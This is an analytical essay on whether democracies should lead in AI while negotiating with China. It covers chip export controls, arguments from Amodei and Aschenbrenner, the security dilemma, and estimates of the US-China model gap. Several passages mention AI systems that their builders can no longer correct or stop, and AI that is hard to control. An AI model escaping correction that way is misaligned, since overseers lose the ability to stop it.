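# Should democracies lead in AI while still negotiating with autocracies?

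## What does it mean to lead in AI and still talk to rivals?

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced American computer chips, targeting those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Four days later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

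Bessent saw no conflict between leading in AI and talking to rivals. In the same interview he said that American AI laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Many governments, companies and scholars share his views that democracies ought to stay ahead of autocracies in AI and that rivals have to talk about dangers none of them can contain alone. But the two views fit together less obviously than he suggested. A government that wants to stay ahead has reason to deny its rivals chips, keep secrets and refuse limits on its own work, yet to reach an agreement it has to make credible offers. How much these aims conflict depends on the kind of lead and the kind of talks the government wants.

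### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Claude Mythos Preview was one in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic released it to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published the following month, described a system that could find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Compute is the processing power, supplied by advanced chips, that companies need to train and run such models. A Chinese firm can buy compute without taking delivery of a chip by renting time on a server in Malaysia, which is why the US Commerce Department targeted such rentals. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking machines or other technology to named countries or firms. American controls allow the chip designer Nvidia to sell China its second-tier H200 chip with a licence, but nothing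 better.

Preeminence is a lead in AI large enough to give its holder the main say over how the technology is used and governed. A lead of a few months is probably not enough. The more hopeful of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 would be preeminence, or close to it. In that scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, China has nothing comparable to the newest of them until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules.

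Engagement is a much looser word. It covers any official or unofficial contact with a rival state, from exchanging information to negotiating binding limits. American and Chinese scientists who compare methods for testing models are engaging, and so were the two governments when they agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Most other writers keep "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work.)

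Some engagement, such as confidence-building measures, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting either side's capabilities. When the United States and China agreed in November 2007 to set up a military hotline, neither had to reduce its forces. Arms control goes further by limiting how states build, test, deploy or use military capabilities, and it tends to provoke domestic opposition. In 1930, Japan's civilian leaders accepted a ratio of seven to ten in lighter warships over the strong objections of their admirals (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*). The understanding that Trump and Xi reached at Shenzhen could become arms control, since it would restrict how each military uses AI. But neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so for now it is a statement of intent.

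### The security dilemma

Jervis's article is about the security dilemma, which underlies the whole debate. The dilemma arises when a state's efforts to defend itself make other states less secure, so that they respond in kind. No world government protects states from one another, and no state can be sure what the others intend.

His best illustration is a railway. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, considered whether Britain should build a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up where it started. Nicholson came down in favour of the railway. Jervis observes that he had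 left a possibility off his list, namely that neither side would build, and that the omission strongly biased the analysis. (It is also telling that Nicholson thought of the British line as defensive and the Russian line as offensive.)

Two countries face what game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma if each ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: it builds alone, neither builds, both build, the other builds alone. Each country then does better by building, whatever the other does. If both governments reason this way, both build, and each gets its third choice when both could have had their second.

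Jervis asked when states can escape the security dilemma. They are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by trusting wrongly, gain little by cheating, benefit greatly from mutual restraint and suffer from mutual competition, and when each expects the other to hold back. Technology and geography matter too. When attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, each state's preparations make the others more afraid. A state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours if defence has the advantage and its preparations are recognisably defensive.

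AI fits the frightening end of this scale well, at least in computer security, because a model that finds flaws for the people who repair them can find the same flaws for an intruder. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to the same model by likening China to swordsmen whose opponents had just mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

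According to the abstract of *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the dilemma explains how states with "fundamentally compatible goals" still end up in competition and at war. It doesn't explain conflicts in which one state wants to dominate the other, and Nazi Germany is the usual example. In those cases, there is no misunderstanding for reassurance to clear up, and restraint helps the aggressor. Much of the argument about China and AI is therefore about whether China has compatible goals or wants to dominate, and officials in Beijing have to ask the same thing about the United States.

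### Ahead in what?

In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). In November Bessent said that China's efforts to build its own AI chips were "probably many years behind". Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Bessent's and Anthropic's estimates can both be true, because Bessent was talking about chips and Anthropic about models.

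Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic upheaval. Compute contributes to all four. Anthropic considers model capability the most important, but a lead on one front does not automatically carry over to the others. Anthropic says China's labs are badly short of chips but not far behind on models. It attributes their closeness to talent, smuggled or rented American chips, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

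A country with the second-best models might still gain more from AI than the leader does if it puts its models to work sooner. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by bringing them into its economy and security services faster and selling them cheaply around the world. Beijing already has an initiative, called AI+, to speed up adoption at home. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI. Much so-called open-source AI is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained model.

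In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks which capabilities to lead on, by how much, and for how long. He grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he wants someone to show how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, and to explain why manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances are left out of the argument.

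The answer depends partly on whether the race has an end. Trump talks as if it does. He said in Ireland in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If there is a finish line, a lead of a few months at the right moment might settle everything. Otherwise the leader has to stay ahead year after year, and assets that are slow to build, like power stations and engineering schools, matter more.

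### Why two countries, and who counts as a democracy

The debate is mostly about the United States and China because, in Anthropic's assessment, China is the only other country with well-resourced and highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier AI. Other states are involved as suppliers and customers. Companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands provide much of the technology inside advanced chips or the machines that make them. So for now, "democracies lead in AI" means that the United States leads in models and depends on a supply chain it shares with several other democracies, whose voters have no say in how an American president or company uses that lead.

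A democracy differs from an autocracy in that free elections can remove its rulers and independent institutions can check them. Real states lie on a scale between the two and move along it, as when a government wins an honest election and then weakens the courts.

American chip policy does not follow the line between democracy and autocracy. The November rule requires data centres abroad to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Newsday reports that it also adds licensing requirements for sales to Brazil and Indonesia, whose voters elect their presidents, and to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk that chips will leak to forbidden destinations, which has little to do with how a country chooses its leaders. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a committed advocate of a democratic bloc,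 does not propose a fixed divide. In an essay on AI policy, he suggests a coalition that would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit countries "less naturally aligned" that agree to meet its standards. He hopes that the whole world might eventually join.

### Four positions

Trump's public position is to lead and refuse limits. Shortly after his September summit with Xi in Washington, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and should not work with China on AI, since "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Within a week he had instead announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with him. Trump reasons that winning would itself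 help to deal with the risks. That assumes the American lead will last, and that the dangers are either exaggerated or manageable by whoever wins. The argument is weak on loss of control, because winning does not help if the people who build a system can no longer correct or stop it. In practice his administration has been less strict than his language, as the dialogue and the Shenzhen agreement show.

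Anthropic wants democracies to lead in AI first and negotiate from strength. It prefers democracies because, it argues, governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. It also argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants to cut, so it would profit from much of what it recommends. That does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the premises closely. The argument assumes that a lead of a year or two is within reach, that the leader would use it to be cautious and to bargain rather than to go faster still, and that China, facing a stronger rival, would come to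 terms rather than redouble its efforts.

Amodei has since shifted his emphasis, writing in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, agreed that development needs to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If the leader slows down, its lead shrinks unless the follower slows down too.

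Bessent's version is to compete but negotiate now, without waiting for a decisive advantage. People who want opposite sides to win can both hold this view. Xi urged safeguards at the September summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), while Chinese firms kept building their own chips. This view assumes that competition and negotiation can proceed side by side, so that a government that loses access to computing power will still keep a promise about weapons. Trump has given some reason to doubt this. He suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based chip buyer, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the wish for good relations was already influencing chip controls.

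Finally, some people want an agreement to stop the race or slow it sharply. The blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written before Xi's September visit, proposes that the United States and China cap the additional data-centre capacity each may build, measured in gigawatts of power. It argues that even a crude cap would buy significant time, because AI systems that improve their own successors will need enormous amounts of new capacity. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai considers a related proposal, a pause by the leading laboratories. They would have to stop together, in several countries and on the same terms, with an effective way to check that the others were complying. A laboratory that paused alone would mostly just fall behind. Opponents reply that an autocracy would carry on in secret because nobody could enforce the deal. The plan therefore works only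 if data centres large enough to matter are hard to hide, and if both governments fear an AI they cannot control more than they fear coming second.

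## Why do some argue that democracies must lead?

People who build AI or invest in it have made much of the case for democratic leadership. Dario Amodei has developed it in a string of essays since October 2024, and in May 2026 his company, Anthropic, turned it into requests to the US government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a starker version in June 2024 under the title *The Free World Must Prevail*. They disagree about how big a lead is enough, but the argument they share runs roughly like this:

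1. AI that outperforms human experts at most mental work may arrive within a few years.
2. It will be the main source of military and economic power, so a state that has it could dominate states only a few years behind.
3. It would let an autocrat rule without the cooperation of human enforcers, perhaps permanently.
4. The countries that build the most advanced AI first will shape the rules for everyone else's use of it.
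5. China's government is the autocracy most able to get there first, and elected governments are likelier to use the technology with restraint.
6. Only a lead for the democracies will reliably stop China from getting ahead.

Therefore democracies, which in practice means the United States and its allies, must get well ahead and stay there.

The timetable is a forecast. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei sees a very strong chance of such AI within a few years but accepts that progress may be far slower, which would remove much of the urgency. The conclusion also depends on the easily overlooked claim that nothing short of a lead is enough.

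### From an entente to a two-year lead

Amodei first set out the strategy, which he called an "entente", in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes the main passages. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer to share the benefits of AI (the carrot). More and more countries would accept the offer, until even the coalition's worst adversaries preferred to give up competing. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Corr, who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, wanted the G7 and NATO to adopt the plan within months. He proposed offering China the benefits only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea.

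By January 2026, the incentives Amodei proposed offering autocracies had shrunk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but that biological weapons might be an exception because even dictators do not want bioterrorism.

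In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described a hopeful scenario for 2028 in which Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and the American lead of 12 to 24 months is still growing. In this scenario, Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and American defenders use AI to shut Chinese hackers out of their networks. The lead also attracts allies and scientists, who then help to extend it.

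In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference through faster adoption and cheap exports, with Huawei and Alibaba running data centres across the world, especially in poorer countries. Chinese military hackers get further into other countries' infrastructure.

Anthropic asks for three things:

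- Close the gaps in chip controls, namely smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement. (The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips goes some way towards this.)
- Punish and deter distillation, with a law that makes it plainly illegal and with freer exchange of information about attacks between American laboratories and the government.
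- Promote exports of American chips and models, so that other countries do not come to rely on Chinese ones.

In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States tightens its controls and pulls ahead. In the other, it doesn't and loses its advantage. Neither includes the possibility that China catches up despite tighter US controls, or that the two governments agree on limits. Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway had a similar gap.

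### Would a lead turn into power?

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), asks readers to picture a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses. Ten million of them work on military strategy, ten million on making drones, ten million on weapons research, and so on. A nation with such a data centre, facing one without it or even one three years behind, might be like Second World War Marines facing "an army of medieval swordsmen".

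Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few years in AI could be decisive in war. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition needed only 100 hours of ground fighting to destroy Iraq's army, which was the fourth largest in the world and had had ample time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the usual pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's lead in 1991. He thinks it would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, and that if AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

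Writers outside the AI laboratories also expect a large shift. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) warns that AI, drones and robots together could quickly move the balance of power towards China unless the United States and Europe change course. It treats the wars in Ukraine and Iran as early signs of this shift.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that such weapons would limit the advantage of even an enormous lead in AI. He gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 7 percent of America's, yet whose nuclear forces make it "quite secure against invasion". To change that, AI would have to let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons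 at once or stop practically all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time, after finding them all, in an operation that nobody can rehearse and against an enemy who can add decoys. Even if a missile shield were perfect, an enemy could smuggle small bombs into the country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon also doubts that ideas become power as fast as Aschenbrenner supposes. A design for a swarm of drones still needs factories to build it and soldiers who know how to use it, and each of these involves thousands of decisions by people who want different things. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre for this point. If Fearon and Scharre are right, the tenfold acceleration applies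 much less to producing weapons and training soldiers to use them than to designing them.

Anthropic takes the opposite view, arguing that when a new model gets better at choosing targets, coordinating swarms or finding software flaws, the regime that controls it can deploy the improvement in weeks. That is believable for existing drones that need only new software, but a state that first has to build a million drones will wait much longer.

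Computer security is the strongest example of an AI lead quickly becoming a practical advantage, because exploiting a flaw doesn't require manufacturing anything. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, China's government would have had first access to it and could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure. Because Anthropic built it first, defenders had a head start.

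The counterfactual is plausible, but it shows only the value of reaching one capability some months early. That advantage shrinks as defenders repair the flaws and rivals build similar models. The counterfactual also assumes that the Chinese laboratory would have shared the model only with the state. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the paper that Chinese laboratories often publish the weights of models with dangerous uses. If one had done so here, Beijing would have had no monopoly, and criminals everywhere would have had the model too. Officials in Beijing already face the reverse situation, because a foreign company reached the capability first and its customers include the national security agencies of China's main rival.

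How long any advantage lasts depends partly on whether armies can adapt commercial AI. Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that if they can, military uses will spread quickly and the first to develop them will gain less than if commercial AI proves hard to adapt. Armies seem able to adapt commercial AI, since Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is already buying commercial models, including some from the company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

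Amodei is not convinced that nuclear weapons would deter an adversary with powerful AI. Such AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear forces, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without a nuclear response ever making sense. He concedes that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

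Fearon calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy offers any protection. Racing for such powers would also make little sense, since people couldn't trust even their own government with them. This is a problem for advocates of a lead, because the more powerful they assume AI will be, the less reassuring it is that a friendly state would control it.

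Fearon accepts that AI could give a state military advantages that fall short of the ability to conquer its rivals. Better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state that could blind an enemy's command systems while protecting its own would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. These are good reasons for the United States and its allies not to fall behind, even for those who reject the comparison to Marines fighting swordsmen. But they do not show that a lead of 12 to 24 months would determine who governs the world.

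### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

Dictators depend on other people to make arrests and fire on crowds, and sometimes those people refuse. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit. It could read a whole country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. Personalised propaganda could shape citizens' opinions over years, and armed drones could suppress any remaining dissent. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could also make a dictatorship permanent. No past dictatorship has lasted forever, but a robotic army and police force programmed to obey one leader would end the risk of coups and uprisings, so nobody could force the regime to correct its mistakes. He says he values democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and a free society can correct its own mistakes.

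Some of this is already happening in Xinjiang, where, Anthropic notes, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications on a scale that human watchers could not have managed. It is harder to believe that such rule would last indefinitely, because the ruler would need machines that obeyed him reliably for decades. Amodei himself writes that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and that training them is more an art than a science. A dictator who replaced his police with AI would have the same problem, and fewer people to help him if the AI went wrong.

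It is also unclear how an American lead would help the people most at risk. How far a government can use AI to repress its citizens depends on how good its own AI is, even if another country has something better. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China catches up with America's 2028 models a year or two later. Unless something else changes, automated repression would reach Chinese citizens after the same delay. Amodei recognizes a version of this problem, which is that several powers could balance one another while each still repressed its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. So a lead protects people inside China only if the leading country uses it, for example to bargain for limits or to keep China short of chips permanently. The argument is stronger for people elsewhere, because China exports surveillance technology and, according to Anthropic, has helped other autocrats suppress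 dissent with it.

### Do the builders write the rules?

The claim that whoever builds first sets the norms is the least supported part of the case. Anthropic mostly asserts it. In Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, American models are better, but Beijing still gains influence over other countries because they run on Chinese data centres and cheap Chinese models. This suggests that influence comes from other countries' reliance on a supplier rather than from building first.

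A large market can also give a government influence over AI. Anthropic takes part in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Anthropic's *Policy* page, although the company does not count Europe among the contenders at the frontier.

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime, which American military power ultimately upheld. The United States did shape the rules as a leading state, but it set the main ones with a rival, at a time when each could destroy the other. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost nineteen years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

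A more modest claim, and one easier to defend, is that whoever builds a model first makes the first decisions about it, including what it will refuse to do and who may use it early. Anthropic made those decisions for Mythos Preview, and they mattered for some months, though nobody else had to follow them.

### Must America lead for China not to?

Even if a Chinese lead would be as bad as Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear, a democratic lead is only one way to avoid it. The two sides could also be roughly level, or neither could build the most dangerous systems. Advocates of democratic leadership therefore have to explain why parity or restraint would not be enough.

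Amodei's case against parity rests on AI's ability to improve itself. He grants that drones can counter drones and that defences against hacking can improve along with attacks, provided the defender has comparably powerful AI. That alone would only require democracies to keep up with autocracies. But he adds that each generation of AI can help to build the next, so a small lead may grow until nobody can close it. If so, parity would not last, and it would matter a great deal which side first used AI to build better AI.

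Opponents of the race metaphor reply in Lawfare that leads in AI erode because rivals rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer the technology, so racing ahead often speeds those rivals up. Anthropic makes a similar complaint about Chinese distillation, but it argues that borrowed ideas are of limited use without the compute to exploit them, which is why its list of requests begins with chips. The two sides therefore disagree about how long China will be short of compute and whether AI self-improvement really is a runaway process. The second question is still open, and the argument against parity depends on it.

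Aschenbrenner dismisses restraint as "fanciful". He argues that two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a lead of months might be decisive, and each would expect the other to break out of any treaty. *The Hopium Wars*, which the physicist Max Tegmark published in October 2024, argues that both sides lose if either builds such AI, because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. Tegmark also says an entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race as well. Both could be right, and that would be the worst case, because restraint would fail and both sides would lose the race that followed.

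A strategy of leading is also unstable. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack before the United States reaches superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it and overthrow its regime without unbearable losses. They call this "a tall order", and a plan that relies on it is hardly safer than a treaty that one side might break.

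### Does the argument misread China?

Nathan Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, objects to the picture of China in Amodei's January essay. His reply, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, argues that "autocratic" describes how a country treats its own people, whereas outsiders should worry about whether it is aggressive. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. Robinson thinks the United States has a much worse record of aggression than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland by force.

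Robinson adds that Amodei never mentions the security dilemma, and that "entente" is an unfortunate word. It recalls the alliances before 1914, when two armed blocs turned a local quarrel into a world war. He argues that Amodei makes China more likely to become an existential threat by treating it as one.

The best reply grants that repression at home does not prove aggression abroad, but points to other evidence. The Chinese government claims Taiwan, a democracy, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Anthropic accuses it of hacking companies and government agencies around the world. Past behaviour is also an imperfect guide, since a state may have held back because it lacked the means, which powerful AI would supply. American voters can remove an aggressive president, whereas Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders. America's record, which Robinson finds bad, is a reason to distrust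 an American monopoly on powerful AI, but it does not make a Chinese monopoly safe.

In the most careful version of the reply, Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend and that they might behave responsibly, but he thinks too much is at stake to count on it. A strategist in Beijing can say the same about Washington, which is why the security dilemma is Robinson's strongest argument. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race may persuade it to start. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which is odd for a government in a race.

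### Who gains from the argument?

Robinson remarks that an arms race would be very profitable for Amodei's company. Anthropic would gain from chip controls, but also from a ban on distillation, which would protect its models from imitation, and from a campaign to export American AI, which would help sell its products. The Decoder reports that critics of Amodei's essay also pointed to the $200 million contract Anthropic had with the Pentagon by January 2026. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner launched a fund to invest in AGI at the same time as his essays. The fund is worth more than $1.5 billion, according to a reading guide from Aalborg University.

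Companies have commercial interests on both sides of the debate. Nvidia makes money selling chips to China, so it would profit from the opposite policy. Amodei also lists AI companies, implicitly including his own, among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. He wants mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, with a government able to block their release, and compares this to aircraft regulation. Skeptics will answer that costly rules favor large companies, and some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition.

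The companies' interest matters most where outsiders have to take their word. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The strongest form of the argument for a lead depends on how quickly an unreleased model is improving its successor, which is much harder for prosecutors and journalists to find out than whether someone is smuggling chips.

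## How far ahead are the democracies, and can they stay there?

Outside testers who measured the American lead in AI models during 2026 mostly put it at four to eight months. The American lead in computing power is far larger, yet Chinese models have many users, including some big American companies. Whether the United States can stay ahead depends on how well its chip controls work and how much a shortage of chips slows a follower.

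### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. The four-month figure may understate the gap, because Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months.

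In April 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, on nine sets of problems in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading models.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations, with each model treated as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model solves the task with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), which is one half when ability and difficulty are equal and rises towards one as ability increases. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight, and then looks for the date when American models reached the ability of DeepSeek's model. On its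 scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made its model look level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one well-known mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so there was little room for a gap to appear. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 percent, and on a set of hacking problems, 32 and 71 percent. Developers can also train their models for public tests. This is a reason to be cautious about Stanford's AI Index, which found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models,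 as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.

CAISI is not neutral either. It is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, and its parent agency, NIST, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to an earlier evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and its estimate of eight months is close to the seven months that Epoch AI found for earlier years.

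In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, thought it was probably the most capable Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But when American and British government testers tried K3 on hacking, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

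Other Chinese models did better at hacking. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

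By August Z.ai had a successor model, GLM-5.3, which was good enough at exploiting software flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model, and placed a DeepSeek model second in cybersecurity, according to the South Korean journalist 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026).

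The gap probably narrowed during 2026, at least among publicly released models, which are the only ones CAISI's comparison covers. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's model in April, Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to selected partners, so the American lead that month was probably longer than eight months. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the gap is between the models each side keeps private.

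### How big is the lead in chips?

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It attributes the figures only to "an analysis" of the two companies' product plans. The figures appear to come from McGuire's December 2025 article *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argued for keeping the controls. These forecasts depend on what the companies have announced and on how many chips Huawei can make.

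These figures also compare two companies, not two countries. They leave out other Chinese chipmakers, the American chips that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled or rented, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic cites a second study, which estimates that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Four percent is a ratio of 25 to one, so the gap between the countries may be less than half the gap between the companies, and smaller still if chips get past the controls.

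Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year and Huawei's grew by half, Huawei's share would still drop from 4 percent to 2. Bessent's remark that Chinese chips were "probably many years behind" likewise describes the size of the gap and gives little indication of how fast China is advancing.

### How are chip controls supposed to slow China down?

Under the controls, Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. According to Anthropic, China also struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy. Without those machines and enough of that memory, Chinese factories can make some AI chips but not enough good ones.

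A lab that is short of chips has to train smaller models or wait longer for each one. It can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to improve its methods. It can also serve fewer customers, so it earns less to spend on the next model. Anthropic expects the effect to grow as AI does more of the research, because a lab with fewer chips will then be able to run fewer AI researchers.

The democracies have vastly more compute than China, yet their best models are so far only months ahead. Anthropic attributes this to evasion. Another possible explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading, since a follower knows which ideas worked and doesn't have to try the ones that failed. If evasion keeps Chinese labs close, better enforcement should widen the gap to something like the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, but if following takes fewer resources, they will stay fairly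 close even with much less compute. Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has managed to separate their effects.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

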